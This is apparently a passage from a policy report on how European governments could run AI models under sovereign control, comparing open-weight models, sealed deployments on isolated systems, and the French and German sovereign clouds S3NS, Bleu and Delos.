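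Open weights remove the conflict over custody because the developer has no secret left to protect. OpenAI has released an open-weight model, GPT OSS. Universities in North Rhine-Westphalia already use it through a shared service, which RWTH Aachen's *KI:Inferenz.nrw Launches Offering for Universities in North Rhine-Westphalia* (2026) announced in March. Staff can use the service's models as a chatbot or connect them to their university's applications. TU Dortmund describes the service as "best effort", with usage limits because hardware is scarce. It expected the first expansion in the second half of 2026. Delos could install GPT OSS without a new agreement with OpenAI, since the Delos platform can run open-source software.

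Commercial hosts offer the same kind of service. The German company Hetzner runs four open models in its own EU data centres, according to *Hetzner startet KI-API mit offenen Modellen* (Cornelißen, 2 December 2026). They include GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, for complex programming and agent tasks, and Kolibri 1, from the German company Aleph Alpha, for conversation and document search in German and English. GLM 5.3 costs €2.52 per million tokens (word fragments) of output, nine times the €0.28 charged for Kolibri 1.

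Hetzner's catalogue illustrates the drawback for a German ministry, because it lists a Chinese model for the most demanding work. A copy on a German server sends nothing to China unless someone connects it, and neither Beijing nor Washington can switch it off. But inspectors cannot read a model's billions of weights as they can read source code, so a political slant or a hidden weakness from training would be hard to find. An agency would have to test the model on its own tasks, and it should do the same with an American one.

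An agency could also combine the arrangements, using a sealed OpenAI model for difficult tasks and keeping an open model installed on the same GPUs in case the keys stopped coming. The open model would give worse answers, but if the agency had connected and tested both models beforehand, it would not have to rebuild its procedures during a crisis.

### Models on isolated systems, S3NS and Bleu

Google has gone further than OpenAI in letting customers run its models on their own premises. In 2025 it announced that its Gemini models would run on Google Distributed Cloud, which customers can install there with no outside connection. The design uses Nvidia's confidential computing to hide the customer's questions from outsiders and Google's weights from the customer. This is the sealed arrangement, but unlike a service that needs a key from the lab at each start, an isolated system cannot contact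 Google, so whatever releases the key has to be inside the system or arrive by hand. If a US order stopped all deliveries, the installed model should keep working until something in it expired, so a buyer should ask when that would be.

Google's example suggests that a leading lab can accept losing the ability to shut off its model remotely, at least for some customers. OpenAI accepted a similar loss in January 2025, when it announced that it would put one of its reasoning models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos, a US government laboratory for nuclear weapons research. That case was easier because the host is OpenAI's own government, so neither export rules nor a foreign state's demands apply.

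S3NS lies between the isolated systems and the public cloud. ANSSI's decision on S3NS does not mention Gemini. The qualified service did not yet include confidential computing, so its first customers could not have used a sealed model within it. SAP's project on S3NS concerns business software, which SAP planned to make available there in the second half of 2026, according to Al Bawaba's *SAP and S3NS Accelerate Trusted Cloud Adoption in France* (2026).

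If S3NS did add Gemini, it would have a simpler supply chain than Delos. Google makes both the cloud software and the model, so S3NS would negotiate updates, keys and emergency rights with one company. Delos would need Microsoft for the platform and OpenAI for the model, and an order against either could damage the service. But S3NS would depend on Google even more than it does now.

Bleu would face the same questions as Delos with any OpenAI model, but it has a French alternative in Mistral AI. At a summit on digital sovereignty in Berlin, SAP announced partnerships with Bleu, Capgemini and Mistral AI to develop AI services for sovereign clouds. If Bleu ran a Mistral model, a US cut-off order against OpenAI or Google would not stop it from getting new versions, and a US disclosure order would have to reach either a French developer that had never seen the prompts or a French operator.

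Mistral would still want to protect any unpublished weights, but French courts would hear a dispute with Bleu, and the French state could compel both companies. That reassures a French ministry, but perhaps reassures a German agency less. The model would also run on American chips and Microsoft's platform, so a broad cut-off of American technology would leave Bleu with a French model on a cloud that no longer received repairs.
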